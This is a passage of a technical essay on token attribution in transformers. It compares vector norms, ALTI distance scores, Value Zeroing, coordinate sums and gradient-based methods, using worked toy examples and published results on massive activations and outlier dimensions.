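Long vectors do cancel inside language models, at least between layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed the largest coordinates through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add extreme values to a few coordinates, the residual connections carry these values through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks add values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks, the fourth block adds the values and the 62nd removes them. The blocks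 between them typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates. If we split the final vector by block and ranked the blocks by the length of their contributions, the fourth and the 62nd would rank highest, although most of what they added had cancelled. Because this split is by component, we can't infer from it how often the contributions of input tokens cancel in the same way.

### Coordinates have no fixed scale

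A model can store the same information in larger or smaller numbers. If we divide the second coordinate of every vector in the example by 10 and multiply its weight by 10, so that $w=(1,-10)$, every contribution to the decision stays the same, and so does the model's output for any input.

| Token | Original norm | Rescaled vector | New norm | Added to the decision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
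| A | 4.24 | (3, 0.3) | 3.01 | 0 |
| B | 2.00 | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2 |
| C | 1.50 | (−1.5, 0) | 1.50 | −1.5 |
| D | 5.00 | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | −5 |
| E | 5.00 | (0, −0.5) | 0.50 | 5 |

D and E fall from first place to last, although they make the largest contributions in both versions. In general, for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$v\cdot w=(vM)\cdot(M^{-1}w)$$

if we treat $v$ as a row and $w$ as a column. The two sides describe the same decision, but the lengths of $v$ and $vM$ usually differ.

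Real transformers allow this freedom in some places. Sun, Canziani and colleagues omit the learned scale of each normalisation from their formulas, because a linear layer always follows and its weight matrix can absorb the scale. A norm measured just after normalisation therefore depends on whether the programmer has merged the scale into that matrix. In an attention head, one can similarly multiply the value matrix and its bias by $M$, and the output matrix by $M^{-1}$, without changing the head's output. This can change the length of the value vector $v(x)$ but not that of $f(x)=v(x)W^O$, which is an argument for measuring after the output matrix, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, and against the shortcut of measuring the value vector itself, as many cache-eviction methods do.

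There is less freedom to rescale coordinates in the residual stream. The normalisation at each block computes a scale from all the coordinates together, so one can't enlarge a single coordinate and simply undo the change in the next weight matrix. Training therefore fixes their relative scale, but nothing in training makes a unit of one coordinate matter as much to the prediction as a unit of another.

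### When vectors crowd into one direction

Norm scores would lose much less information if all contribution vectors pointed the same way, because their cosines with $w$ would be equal and the longest vector would also make the largest contribution. There is some reason to expect this, since the internal vectors of transformers are anisotropic, meaning they cluster in a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly over all directions.

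Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words. The average would be 0 if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, where the vectors of randomly chosen words pointed in nearly the same direction. The vectors of BERT and of ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, were anisotropic too.

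A norm score measures the contribution vectors that add up to a token's vector, rather than the whole vector. Ferrando and colleagues compared the two on 500 film-review sentences. The outputs of the attention block pointed in similar directions, while the directions of the contribution vectors varied much more and were spread almost evenly in the early layers. A norm score therefore compares only the lengths of the vectors whose directions vary most, which is one of their two reasons for using distance instead.

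### How a few coordinates can decide a length

Their other reason is that Euclidean length squares every coordinate. If one coordinate of a vector is $k$ times as large as each of the other $d-1$, its share of the squared length is

$$\frac{k^2}{k^2+d-1}$$

If one coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector is 28 times as large as each of the others, it makes up about half of the squared length but only 3.5 per cent of the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm). *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) traces this concern to Aggarwal and colleagues, who argued in 2001 that L1 is often more meaningful in high dimensions because a few large coordinates can dominate L2, the ordinary length.

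Transformers do have such coordinates. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) gives the usual definition of an outlier dimension: its values are consistently more than three or five standard deviations in size. Outliers near these thresholds are harmless, since a coordinate five times as large as the rest makes up about 3 per cent of the squared length, but much larger ones cause trouble.

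Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call these rogue dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could compute how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine between random tokens. They used 500,000 pairs from Wikipedia.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | From the largest coordinate | From the next two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 20.9% |
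| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 28.2% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

Removing five coordinates lowered the average cosine to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. The "narrow cone" is therefore mostly a large offset along a few axes. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. At those values, that coordinate makes up nearly 99 per cent of a token vector's squared length.

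Timkey and van Schijndel also tested Euclidean distance, by removing the coordinates with the highest variance and checking how well distances computed from the rest predicted the original ones. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing three of the 768 coordinates reduced the explained variance from nearly 100 per cent to 0.2 per cent. In BERT, distances without the three most variable coordinates still explained over 96 per cent of the variance in layers 1 to 8, and only layer 11 fell below 75 per cent, to 43 per cent. However, distance is a milder test than length, because subtracting two vectors removes any constant they share, which their lengths would include.

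Value Zeroing blanks one token's value vector and measures how far the other tokens' vectors move. Its scores were nearly the same with and without a correction for rogue dimensions, which seems to contradict the concern about them. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) suggests that the correction made little difference because the method compares each token with itself, which norm scores do not do.

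### Does the model use its largest coordinates?

A vector's length might still be a good score when its largest coordinates dominate it, if those coordinates also matter most to the prediction. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero, in one of the last four layers at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to the cosine and its effect on the predictions was smaller.

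Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found the opposite. They identified two outlier dimensions in BERT-base, 308 and 381, by their unusual normalisation parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and set those parameters to zero in the final normalisation of all twelve layers. This changed only 48 numbers, but BERT's loss at predicting masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling random pairs of other dimensions raised it to only 2.31. Disabling the two outliers in a BERT model already fine-tuned for sentiment reduced accuracy by 20.8 points. The drop was only 1.7 points when they were disabled before fine-tuning, so the model could learn to do without them.

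The results differ partly because one experiment altered a single late layer and the other altered every layer. Setting a coordinate to zero is also a harsh test if its normal value is a large constant, because the model may depend on that constant even though it carries no information about the text. Work on larger models separated dependence on the constant from dependence on information about the text.

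### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found individual values in the residual stream that were thousands of times larger than the rest. They count a value as a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four in a text, all in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

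At the first token, the two coordinates average about 2,557 and −1,507, compared with a median of 0.2. Their squares add up to 8.8 million. A LLaMA2-7B vector has 4,094 other coordinates, and even if each had a size of 1, five times the median, their squares would add only 4,094. The two coordinates would then make up 99.95 per cent of the squared length. Adding absolute values instead of squares would lower their share to about half, which is still a lot for two coordinates.

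Sun, Chen and colleagues then replaced the massive activations in two ways. Setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear made perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94 per cent. The model therefore depends on these values but works just as well when they are constant, so they act like the bias terms of a linear layer. In the layers that contain them, the length of the first token's vector is nearly the same for every text. A norm score that includes this vector will rate the first token as important whatever the text is about, and that rating doesn't help explain why one review came out positive and another negative.

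*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports massive coordinates in every model examined so far, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) argues that they are the main reason token vectors in the middle layers compress into a few directions. Massive coordinates probably also explain the GPT-2 distances above. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists three of them in GPT-2, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that such coordinates rise together in almost fixed proportions. If the three in GPT-2 do so too, removing one would leave two others carrying the same signal. That matches Timkey and van Schijndel's results for layer 9, where removing one coordinate left 99 per cent of the variance explained and removing three left almost none.

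The same measurements also show that massive activations affect few positions and that the late blocks remove them before the output. They therefore have little effect on a norm taken at the last layer, but they still affect methods that collect norms from every layer. Other positions can still have ordinary outliers. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten outlier features in LLaMA2-7B that are large at many tokens and don't overlap with the two massive coordinates. Massive activations may also be avoidable, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text.

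### What a short vector does guarantee

Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the norm sets a limit on a vector's contribution to a linear decision:

$$|w\cdot v|\le\|w\|\,\|v\|$$

In the three-token example $\|w\|$ is 1.41, so A can add or subtract at most 6, B at most 2.83 and C at most 2.12. Their actual contributions have sizes 0, 2 and 1.5. A token with a vector shorter than 0.35 could not reverse the decision on its own, because its contribution would be smaller than the margin of 0.5. The limits add up, so a group of tokens whose lengths sum to less than 0.35 could not reverse it either.

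A norm score can therefore rule tokens out, but it can't establish that a token matters. Kobayashi and colleagues justify their score by saying that a larger vector contributes more to the sum. That isn't always true, because a vector's length only limits how much it can contribute. Their best example, the short vectors of BERT's separator token, relies only on the fact that a short vector can't contribute much.

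Lengths can also give a good ranking if they differ much more than the cosines do. Within one attention head, the weights of two tokens may differ by a factor of 100. If their vectors $f(x)$ are equally long, the token with the smaller weight would need a cosine 100 times as large to make the same contribution. Such large differences make norm scores more reliable when most tokens are negligible, but help little in ordering the few that remain.

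The guarantee covers a direct linear effect. For a vector in the middle of a network, $w$ must represent all the later layers, which are linear only if the attention weights, the standard deviations and the multipliers of the activation functions are held fixed. The inequality then limits the share that the decomposition assigns to a token, but not the effect of removing that token.

Through attention, a vector can affect a decision far more than its own share of the sum suggests. Suppose a head in the next layer attends to two positions with values (5, 0) and (0, 5), and their raw attention scores before the softmax are 0 and 5. The second position gets 99.3 per cent of the weight, and the head adds −4.93 to the decision. Now add a vector of length 0.1 to the first position's input, and suppose that large query and key weights turn it into a rise of 10 in that position's raw score. The two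 weights swap, and the head adds about 4.93 instead. If the value and output matrices don't lengthen vectors, the short vector's own share of the decision is at most 0.14, but adding it changes the decision by almost 10.

Feed-forward networks can amplify a short vector too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, in the blocks that create massive activations, an affected output coordinate is approximately

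$$\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the block's normalised input, $s$ is a direction of length 1 and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Suppose other tokens contribute 10 to $s\cdot h$ and one token contributes 0.1. That token alone would produce $0.01\lambda$, but adding it to the others raises the output from $100\lambda$ to $102.01\lambda$, an increase 201 times as large. Its effect depends on what the other tokens have supplied, which its own length can't reflect.

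Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger for massive activations to a single coordinate of the block's input, whose position is fixed for each model. The activations appear once this coordinate's value is high enough, or low enough in some models. A short contribution vector along this coordinate could move its value past the threshold, while a much longer vector in other directions might not change it.

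## Scoring a token by distance

A distance score accounts for direction by comparing each contribution vector with the sum of all the vectors. Ferrando and colleagues based ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) on this comparison because they wanted a score that depends on a vector's direction and that a few outlier dimensions can't dominate.

ALTI splits the attention block in the same way as Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 analysis, which covers the residual connection and the first normalisation but not the feed-forward network. Let $y$ be the block's output at one position and $t_j$ the contribution vector of token $j$. The Manhattan distance between them adds up the absolute differences, coordinate by coordinate:

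$$d_j=\|y-t_j\|_1=\sum_k |y_k-t_{j,k}|$$

A small distance should mean a large contribution, so ALTI subtracts the distance from the output's own L1 length. It then sets negative results to zero and divides by the sum, which makes the shares add up to 1:

$$c_j=\frac{\max(0,\;\|y\|_1-d_j)}{\sum_m \max(0,\;\|y\|_1-d_m)}$$

In the three-token example, the total is (3.5, 3), with an L1 length of 6.5.

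| Token | Vector | Distance to total | 6.5 minus distance | Share | Added to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 0.5 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | (2, 0) | 4.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| C | (−1.5, 0) | 8 | −1.5, set to 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

A still has the highest score, although it adds nothing to the decision. Its share is even larger than with norm scores, where it has 0.55 of the summed lengths. C gets no share, although it opposes the outcome.

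### What the formula measures

The vector $y-t_j$ is the output minus token $j$'s part, so ALTI's score before clipping is how much the output's L1 length falls when the token's vector is removed. Each coordinate contributes to the score separately. If the token's part of a coordinate has the same sign as the total and is no larger in magnitude, the token gets full credit for it. Any excess over the total reduces the credit by the same amount, and a part with the opposite sign counts against the token.

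No part in the example overshoots the total, so the unclipped scores are simple sums, with 3 + 3 = 6 for A, 2 for B and −1.5 for C. They add up to 6.5, the length of the output. C's negative score shows that it opposes the output, but clipping sets that score to zero.

The vectors D = (0, 5) and E = (0, −5) cancel each other. They tied for first place with norm scores, but ALTI gives A 0.67, B 0.22, D 0.11, and C and E nothing. E gets no share because it points away from the total, even though it raises the decision score by 5, more than any other token.

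By the triangle inequality, the unclipped score can't exceed the length of $t_j$, so a short vector such as that of BERT's separator still has a low score. A long vector no longer has a high score automatically. If we use Euclidean distance instead, the score is positive only when

$$2\,y\cdot t_j>\|t_j\|^2$$

A vector at right angles to the output therefore gets zero, however long it is.

### Replacing only the local score

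Ferrando and colleagues tested different scores while keeping the rest of the method the same, including the use of rollout to combine layers. They first replaced norms with Euclidean (L2) distance, which accounts for direction but still squares the outlier dimensions. They then replaced L2 with Manhattan (L1) distance. The table shows comprehensiveness for BERT, where higher is better. SST-2 consists of short film-review sentences, IMDB of full film reviews and Yelp of business reviews. In the agreement task, the model must decide whether a masked verb is singular or plural.

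| Dataset | Norms | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| IMDB | 0.148 | 0.286 | 0.308 |
| Yelp | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.221 |
| Verb agreement | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 |

L2 distance beat norms on all four datasets in BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It also had better sufficiency in all twelve cases. Switching from L2 to L1 made much less difference, adding on average about 0.01 to comprehensiveness in BERT and 0.04 in the other two models. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that BERT gained less because its vectors are less anisotropic.

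Of the two reasons for abandoning norms, direction therefore seems to matter far more than outlier dimensions, at least in these models. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate direction. A distance score also gives some tokens a score of exactly zero, which a norm score does only for a zero vector, and these zeros may themselves help when rollout multiplies the layers' tables.

### Comparison with gradient methods

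The main comparison was between ALTI and three kinds of gradient score: the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a text of mask tokens as the baseline, and gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient entry by entry with the token's input vector. All three produce a vector for each token, which was then reduced to its length or mean. The table gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for BERT (lower sufficiency is better).

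| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.083 / 0.101 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.207 / 0.073 | 0.213 / 0.054 | 0.087 / 0.098 | 0.285 / 0.145 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.211 / 0.112 | 0.179 / 0.063 | 0.106 / 0.022 | 0.317 / 0.174 |
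| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI had the highest comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, except for BERT on Yelp, where it tied for best sufficiency. Ferrando and colleagues report that its comprehensiveness was on average 58 per cent higher than that of integrated gradients with lengths. That figure matches the average for BERT's four datasets, but the average gain over all twelve combinations is about 39 per cent. The gains range from 3 per cent for DistilBERT on verb agreement to 130 per cent for BERT on Yelp. The Yelp gain is uncertain because ALTI's comprehensiveness there is 0.255 in the main comparison but 0.221 in the ablation.

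According to the paper, ALTI stands out on longer texts. The Yelp results support this, but on IMDB its lead over the best gradient method was 0.094, the same as on the short sentences of SST-2.

The gradient scores also lack signs here, because a length is never negative and the paper's formula for the mean takes absolute values first. The paper therefore doesn't compare ALTI with a gradient score that separates evidence for the label from evidence against it.

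GlobEnc also includes the layer's second normalisation, so Ferrando and colleagues tried adding that to ALTI. The results on SST-2 hardly changed.

They also fine-tuned ten BERT models on SST-2, differing only in their random starting weights, to check whether the explanations stayed the same. They compared each pair of models by the overlap between their highest-scoring quarters of tokens and by the rank correlation of all the scores. On both measures, ALTI's explanations were more consistent across models than those of the gradient methods.

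This is useful if the models work alike, as their near-identical predictions suggest, but two models can reach the same label through different words. Agreement also doesn't establish faithfulness, because a method that always highlighted the longest words would give the same result for all ten models without using any information from them.

### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues used distance differently in Value Zeroing, the method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* mentioned earlier. To score token $j$ in a layer, they set its value vector to zero in every head and recompute the rest of the layer. They then compare the new output at position $i$, written $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$, with the original one:

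$$C_{i,j}=1-\cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\big)$$

The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. Deleting the token from the layer's input would alter those weights, and the score would then mix the loss of the token's content with a change in where the model attends. The residual connection also stays intact, so a token keeps its own vector even when its value vector is zero.

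The main advantage is that the comparison takes place after the feed-forward network and the second normalisation. Recomputing the network also requires no convention for splitting it. In the earlier example, two tokens supplied 3 and −2 to an activation function, and the output was 1. Without the first token the output falls to 0, and without the second it rises to 3. These changes of −1 and +2 are facts about the network, but they can't serve as shares of the output. The second token also ranks higher by this measure, whereas the first ranks higher under both integrated gradients and Shapley values.

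Applying cosine distance to the three-token example, without any further processing, gives this:

| Token removed | Remaining vector | Cosine distance | Decision score, originally 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 0.241 | 0.5 |
| B | (1.5, 3) | 0.078 | −1.5 |
| C | (5, 3) | 0.014 | 2 |

A again has the highest score. C still has a small score, but this score doesn't show that removing C moves the decision in the opposite direction from removing B.

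Cosine distance also ignores length. If a token contributed (1.75, 1.5), half the total, removing it would halve the decision score, but the cosine distance would be 0. This matters less in BERT, where each layer ends with a normalisation that brings every vector to a similar scale. In models that normalise before each block, later additions can more easily outweigh a shorter vector in the residual stream. Mohebbi and colleagues repeated part of their test with Euclidean distance and a rank-based distance, and found the same pattern in BERT.

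### Three evaluations of Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues used sentences in which a single cue word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, they masked "do" and asked the model to choose between "do" and "does". The right choice depends on "pictures". Their 4,276 examples cover agreement between subjects and verbs, determiners and nouns, and pronouns and the words they refer to. BERT answered 96 per cent correctly before fine-tuning and 99 per cent after, so it must have used the cue somehow.

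The first test measured how much of each method's score fell on the cue word in each layer. Value Zeroing put a larger share there than the other methods of measuring context mixing did in every layer. Results were similar for RoBERTa and for ELECTRA, another encoder. Raw attention did worse than random scores.

Next, they trained a simple classifier on the masked word's vector from each layer to detect whether the answer was singular or plural. If a score correctly shows where the model picks up the cue, it should be higher in layers where the classifier does well. In the last test, they blanked out each input word in turn and measured how much the correct answer's probability fell. They combined the layers by rollout and compared each method's scores with these falls. The table gives the rank correlations before and after fine-tuning BERT.

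| Method | With the classifier, by layer | With the effect of blanking out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Norms of the attention output | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norms, with the residual connection | −0.35 / −0.24 | 0.03 / −0.05 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Value Zeroing came first in both tests, but the comparison by layer is weak evidence. It rests on only twelve layers, and the classifier improves steadily with depth, so any score that puts more weight on the cue in later layers will correlate well. Gradient scores put less weight on the cue in later layers, and their correlations were between −0.77 and −1.00.

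The layer tests probably also put ALTI at a disadvantage. ALTI counts the residual connection, which gives much of the score to the masked word itself and leaves less for the cue. Adding the residual connection had the same effect on norm scores, changing their correlation from 0.52 to −0.35. Value Zeroing excludes the residual connection by design. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that the vector it carries already contains context from earlier layers, so counting it as the token's own makes BERT appear to mix in less context than it does.

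Of the three tests, blanking out words comes closest to testing faithfulness. Value Zeroing, the winning score, reached a correlation of at most 0.31 on this test, so it was only loosely related to the effect of removing a word from the input.

### Distance to the total and effect on the decision

Both methods account for direction, which the norm score leaves out, but they use the direction of the layer's whole output. Much of that output doesn't affect a particular decision. In the three-token example, the vector closest to the total, A, is the one that makes no difference to the choice.

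Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, encountered the same problem with generative models. They used ALTI's local score without its rollout and applied it to any sum of vectors in the residual stream, including the outputs of single attention heads and feed-forward networks. Their program works backwards from the final vector and keeps only connections whose score exceeds a threshold. It runs the model once and took 5 seconds on 50 prompts, compared with a reported 8 minutes for a method that repeatedly alters the model's internal values.

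In one test, Ferrando and Voita gave GPT-2 small sentences about a gift, which the model had to complete with the right recipient's name, Mary or John. The routes contained most of the heads that earlier experiments had linked to this task. They also contained heads that were active on nearly every prompt, such as those that copy information from the previous token, because the distance score finds whatever built the vector, whether or not it is specific to the task. These general-purpose heads dropped out only when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting set of prompts with three different names.

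In Llama 2 7B, almost every attention head and feed-forward network between the first few layers and the last few appeared to have little effect on the first full stop in a text. Ferrando and Voita found that this full stop acts like the start-of-text marker for later tokens. The massive activations at that token may also affect the score, although the experiments didn't test this. A residual vector with two huge coordinates can account for most of the total's L1 length, leaving only a small share for anything a block adds.

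#### Restoring the sign

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, object that distance can't tell whether a vector reinforces or opposes the total. For the raw distance this is correct: a vector three times the total and a vector exactly opposite to it are both at a distance of twice the total's length. They replace distance with a projection,

$$\frac{y\cdot t_j}{\|y\|^2}$$

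which has a sign and adds up to 1 over all the vectors. In the example, A gets 0.92, B 0.33 and C −0.25. C's sign is back, but A still leads, because the projection is also measured against the total. For E, the sign is even misleading. Its projection is −0.71, although it adds 5 to the decision score. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) had already replaced ALTI's distance with a dot product for studying translation, dividing by the length of the token's input vector.

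Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their score on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by zeroing the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens in every layer. This raised perplexity more than doing the same to the tokens ranked highest by attention weights or norm scores. They did not include ALTI in the comparison. The test supports using the angle to the total, but it does not show whether the sign helps, because they ranked tokens by the absolute value of the projection.

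#### From the vector to the prediction

A distance within one layer also doesn't measure what later layers do with that layer's output. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI doesn't take the classifier into account and can't give separate explanations for different classes. It returns the same scores whether the label being explained is positive or negative.

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) addressed this limit by applying Value Zeroing to GPT-2 as well as BERT. The models had to produce the last pronoun in short biographies that contained two to six cues, which are words that reveal the person's gender. According to Value Zeroing, BERT built the pronoun's vector mainly from the first cue, while GPT-2 relied on later ones.

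They then tested the prediction directly by making a gender-reversed version of each biography and replacing one token's value vector in the original with the corresponding vector from that version. They measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. This measure can be positive or negative, is specific to one answer, and includes the effects of all later layers, but it requires a suitable contrasting text for every example.

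The two methods mostly agreed, except for GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, typically a first name and a surname. Value Zeroing had given the first cue the smallest role in GPT-2, but replacing the first name's value changed the prediction more than replacing the surname's. Amirzadeh and colleagues point out that a surname doesn't reveal gender unless the model has memorised the person. The surname can still move the vector from which GPT-2 predicts the next word.

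## Adding up a vector's coordinates

Adding up the entries of a contribution vector has two advantages over measuring its length. The score can be negative, and the tokens' scores add up to the sum of the whole vector's entries. Taking the mean of the entries instead gives the same ranking, because it divides every token's sum by the same number.

The problem becomes clear when we write the sum as a dot product:

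$$\sum_k v_k = v\cdot(1,1,\dots,1)$$

A coordinate sum is therefore a linear decision score with every weight set to 1. The model has learned its own weights, some of them negative, and it has no reason to use this particular direction. The three-token example, with the two cancelling tokens D and E added, gives these scores:

| Token | Vector | Coordinate sum | Added to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
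| A | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (−1.5, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| D | (0, 5) | 5 | −5 |
| E | (0, −5) | −5 | 5 |

The sum is right for B and C only because their second coordinate, which the decision subtracts, is zero. A still has the highest score. D and E get the wrong sign, which is arguably worse than having no sign, as with the norm score, because D now looks like evidence for the decision it opposes.

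The sign of a coordinate can also be arbitrary. In a model such as Llama 2, whose normalisation doesn't subtract the mean, we can flip the sign of one coordinate in every internal vector, and of the matching weights, without changing any output. If we flip the second coordinate in the example, A becomes (3, −3) and its sum falls from 6 to 0. The sums are now correct for all five tokens, because the decision weights have become (1, 1). In a real model with thousands of coordinates, it would be a coincidence for the decision weights to match a plain sum in this way.

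### Why the sum vanishes after layer normalisation

In models that do subtract the mean, such as BERT and GPT-2, the direction (1, 1, …, 1) is special, because normalisation removes everything that lies along it. In the split that Modarressi and colleagues take over from Kobayashi and colleagues, each token's part $v$ has its own mean $\mu(v)$ subtracted. With $d$ coordinates, the result always sums to zero:

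$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big(v_k-\mu(v)\big)=d\,\mu(v)-d\,\mu(v)=0$$

For example, (3, 1) has mean 2 and becomes (1, −1). Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the whole vector leaves the sum at zero. Only the learned scale $\gamma$ can change it. If $\bar\gamma$ is the average of the scale's entries, the sum after scaling is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k\gamma_k\big(v_k-\mu(v)\big)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k(\gamma_k-\bar\gamma)\big(v_k-\mu(v)\big)$$

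The right-hand side is zero if all the entries of $\gamma$ are equal. Otherwise, it measures how well the token's vector lines up with the entries' deviations from their mean. With $\sigma=1$ and $\gamma=(1.2, 0.8)$, the vector (1, −1) becomes (1.2, −0.8), and its sum is 0.4. With $\gamma=(0.8, 1.2)$, it becomes (0.8, −1.2), and its sum is −0.4. The first coordinate minus the second is 2 in both cases, so the token contributes equally to the decision even though its score changes sign.

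Taking the sum before normalisation doesn't help, because the sum is $d\,\mu(v)$ and normalisation removes the mean $\mu(v)$. The vectors (3, 1) and (103, 101) have sums of 4 and 204, but both become (1, −1) when their means are subtracted.

Bias terms add another distortion. Modarressi and colleagues divide the learned shift $\beta$ among the tokens, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so each token's coordinate sum also includes its share of the sum of $\beta$. If the scale were the same for every coordinate, the ranking of tokens after normalisation would depend only on these shares.

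One could also merge the scale at BERT's last layer into the first matrix of the classification head. The predictions would stay the same, but every token's sum, apart from the bias, would become exactly zero. These results follow from the formula for layer normalisation. The size of the leftover sums in a trained model depends on how uneven its scale is.

### When adding the coordinates is right

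The sum becomes meaningful if we first multiply each coordinate by its effect on the output. Gradient × input does this for a token's input vector $x$ and an output score $f$:

$$x\cdot\nabla_x f=\sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}$$

Each term estimates how much one coordinate adds to the output, in the output's units. The product now includes the sign of each weight, so opposing coordinates can cancel as they do in the model. For the linear decision in the example, the gradient is (1, −1) for every token.

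| Token | Coordinates × gradient | Signed sum | L2 norm | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3) | 0 | 4.24 | 3 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | (−1.5, 0) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| All three | | 0.5 | 7.74 | 4.75 |

The signed sums are the exact contributions, and they add up to the decision score. Taking a norm or a mean of absolute values ranks A first again and hides that C counts against the outcome. The resulting totals, 7.74 and 4.75, don't correspond to anything in the model.

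The norm of the products also depends on the choice of axes. If we describe the same vectors by their components along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled to length 1, A becomes (4.24, 0), the gradient becomes (0, 1.41), and both products are zero. The norm of A's products falls from 4.24 to 0, while their signed sum stays 0.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids choosing between norm and sum by treating the token itself as the input. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the gradient leaves a single non-zero number, which by the chain rule equals the signed sum $x\cdot\nabla_x f$ over the embedding's coordinates. The only choice left is whether to keep the sign, and the paper considers both versions.

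Integrated gradients, which Kobayashi and colleagues used to split the feed-forward network, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $b$. Writing $x$ for the vectors of all tokens together,

$$\mathrm{IG}_k=(x_k-b_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,dt,\qquad \sum_k \mathrm{IG}_k=f(x)-f(b)$$

The second equation holds because the terms together integrate the change in $f$ along the line. A token's signed sum is its share of the change from the baseline. The shares of all tokens add up to the whole change, a property called completeness or conservation.

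Gradient × input attributions add up to the output for a linear function without a constant term, but not in general. For the function $f=x_1x_2$ at $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$, the output is 6, but gradient × input assigns 6 to each input, for a total of 12. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 3 to each.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the L2 norm of a plain gradient, one not multiplied by the input, measures the largest change in the output that a very small shift of a token's embedding could cause, relative to the size of the shift. This is the token's sensitivity, not its contribution. In the example, A, B and C all have a gradient norm of 1.41, although their contributions differ. The sum of a plain gradient's coordinates measures the effect of adding the same small number to every coordinate of the embedding, which is a much odder thing to measure.

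### Gradients through normalisation and attention

Transformers break the addition rule for gradient × input in two places, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved. The first is layer normalisation. Gradient × input measures how fast the output changes as we stretch the input vector, but normalisation undoes any stretch. If $R$ denotes a coordinate's gradient × input score, $y$ the output of the normalisation and $\epsilon$ the small constant that programs add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, then

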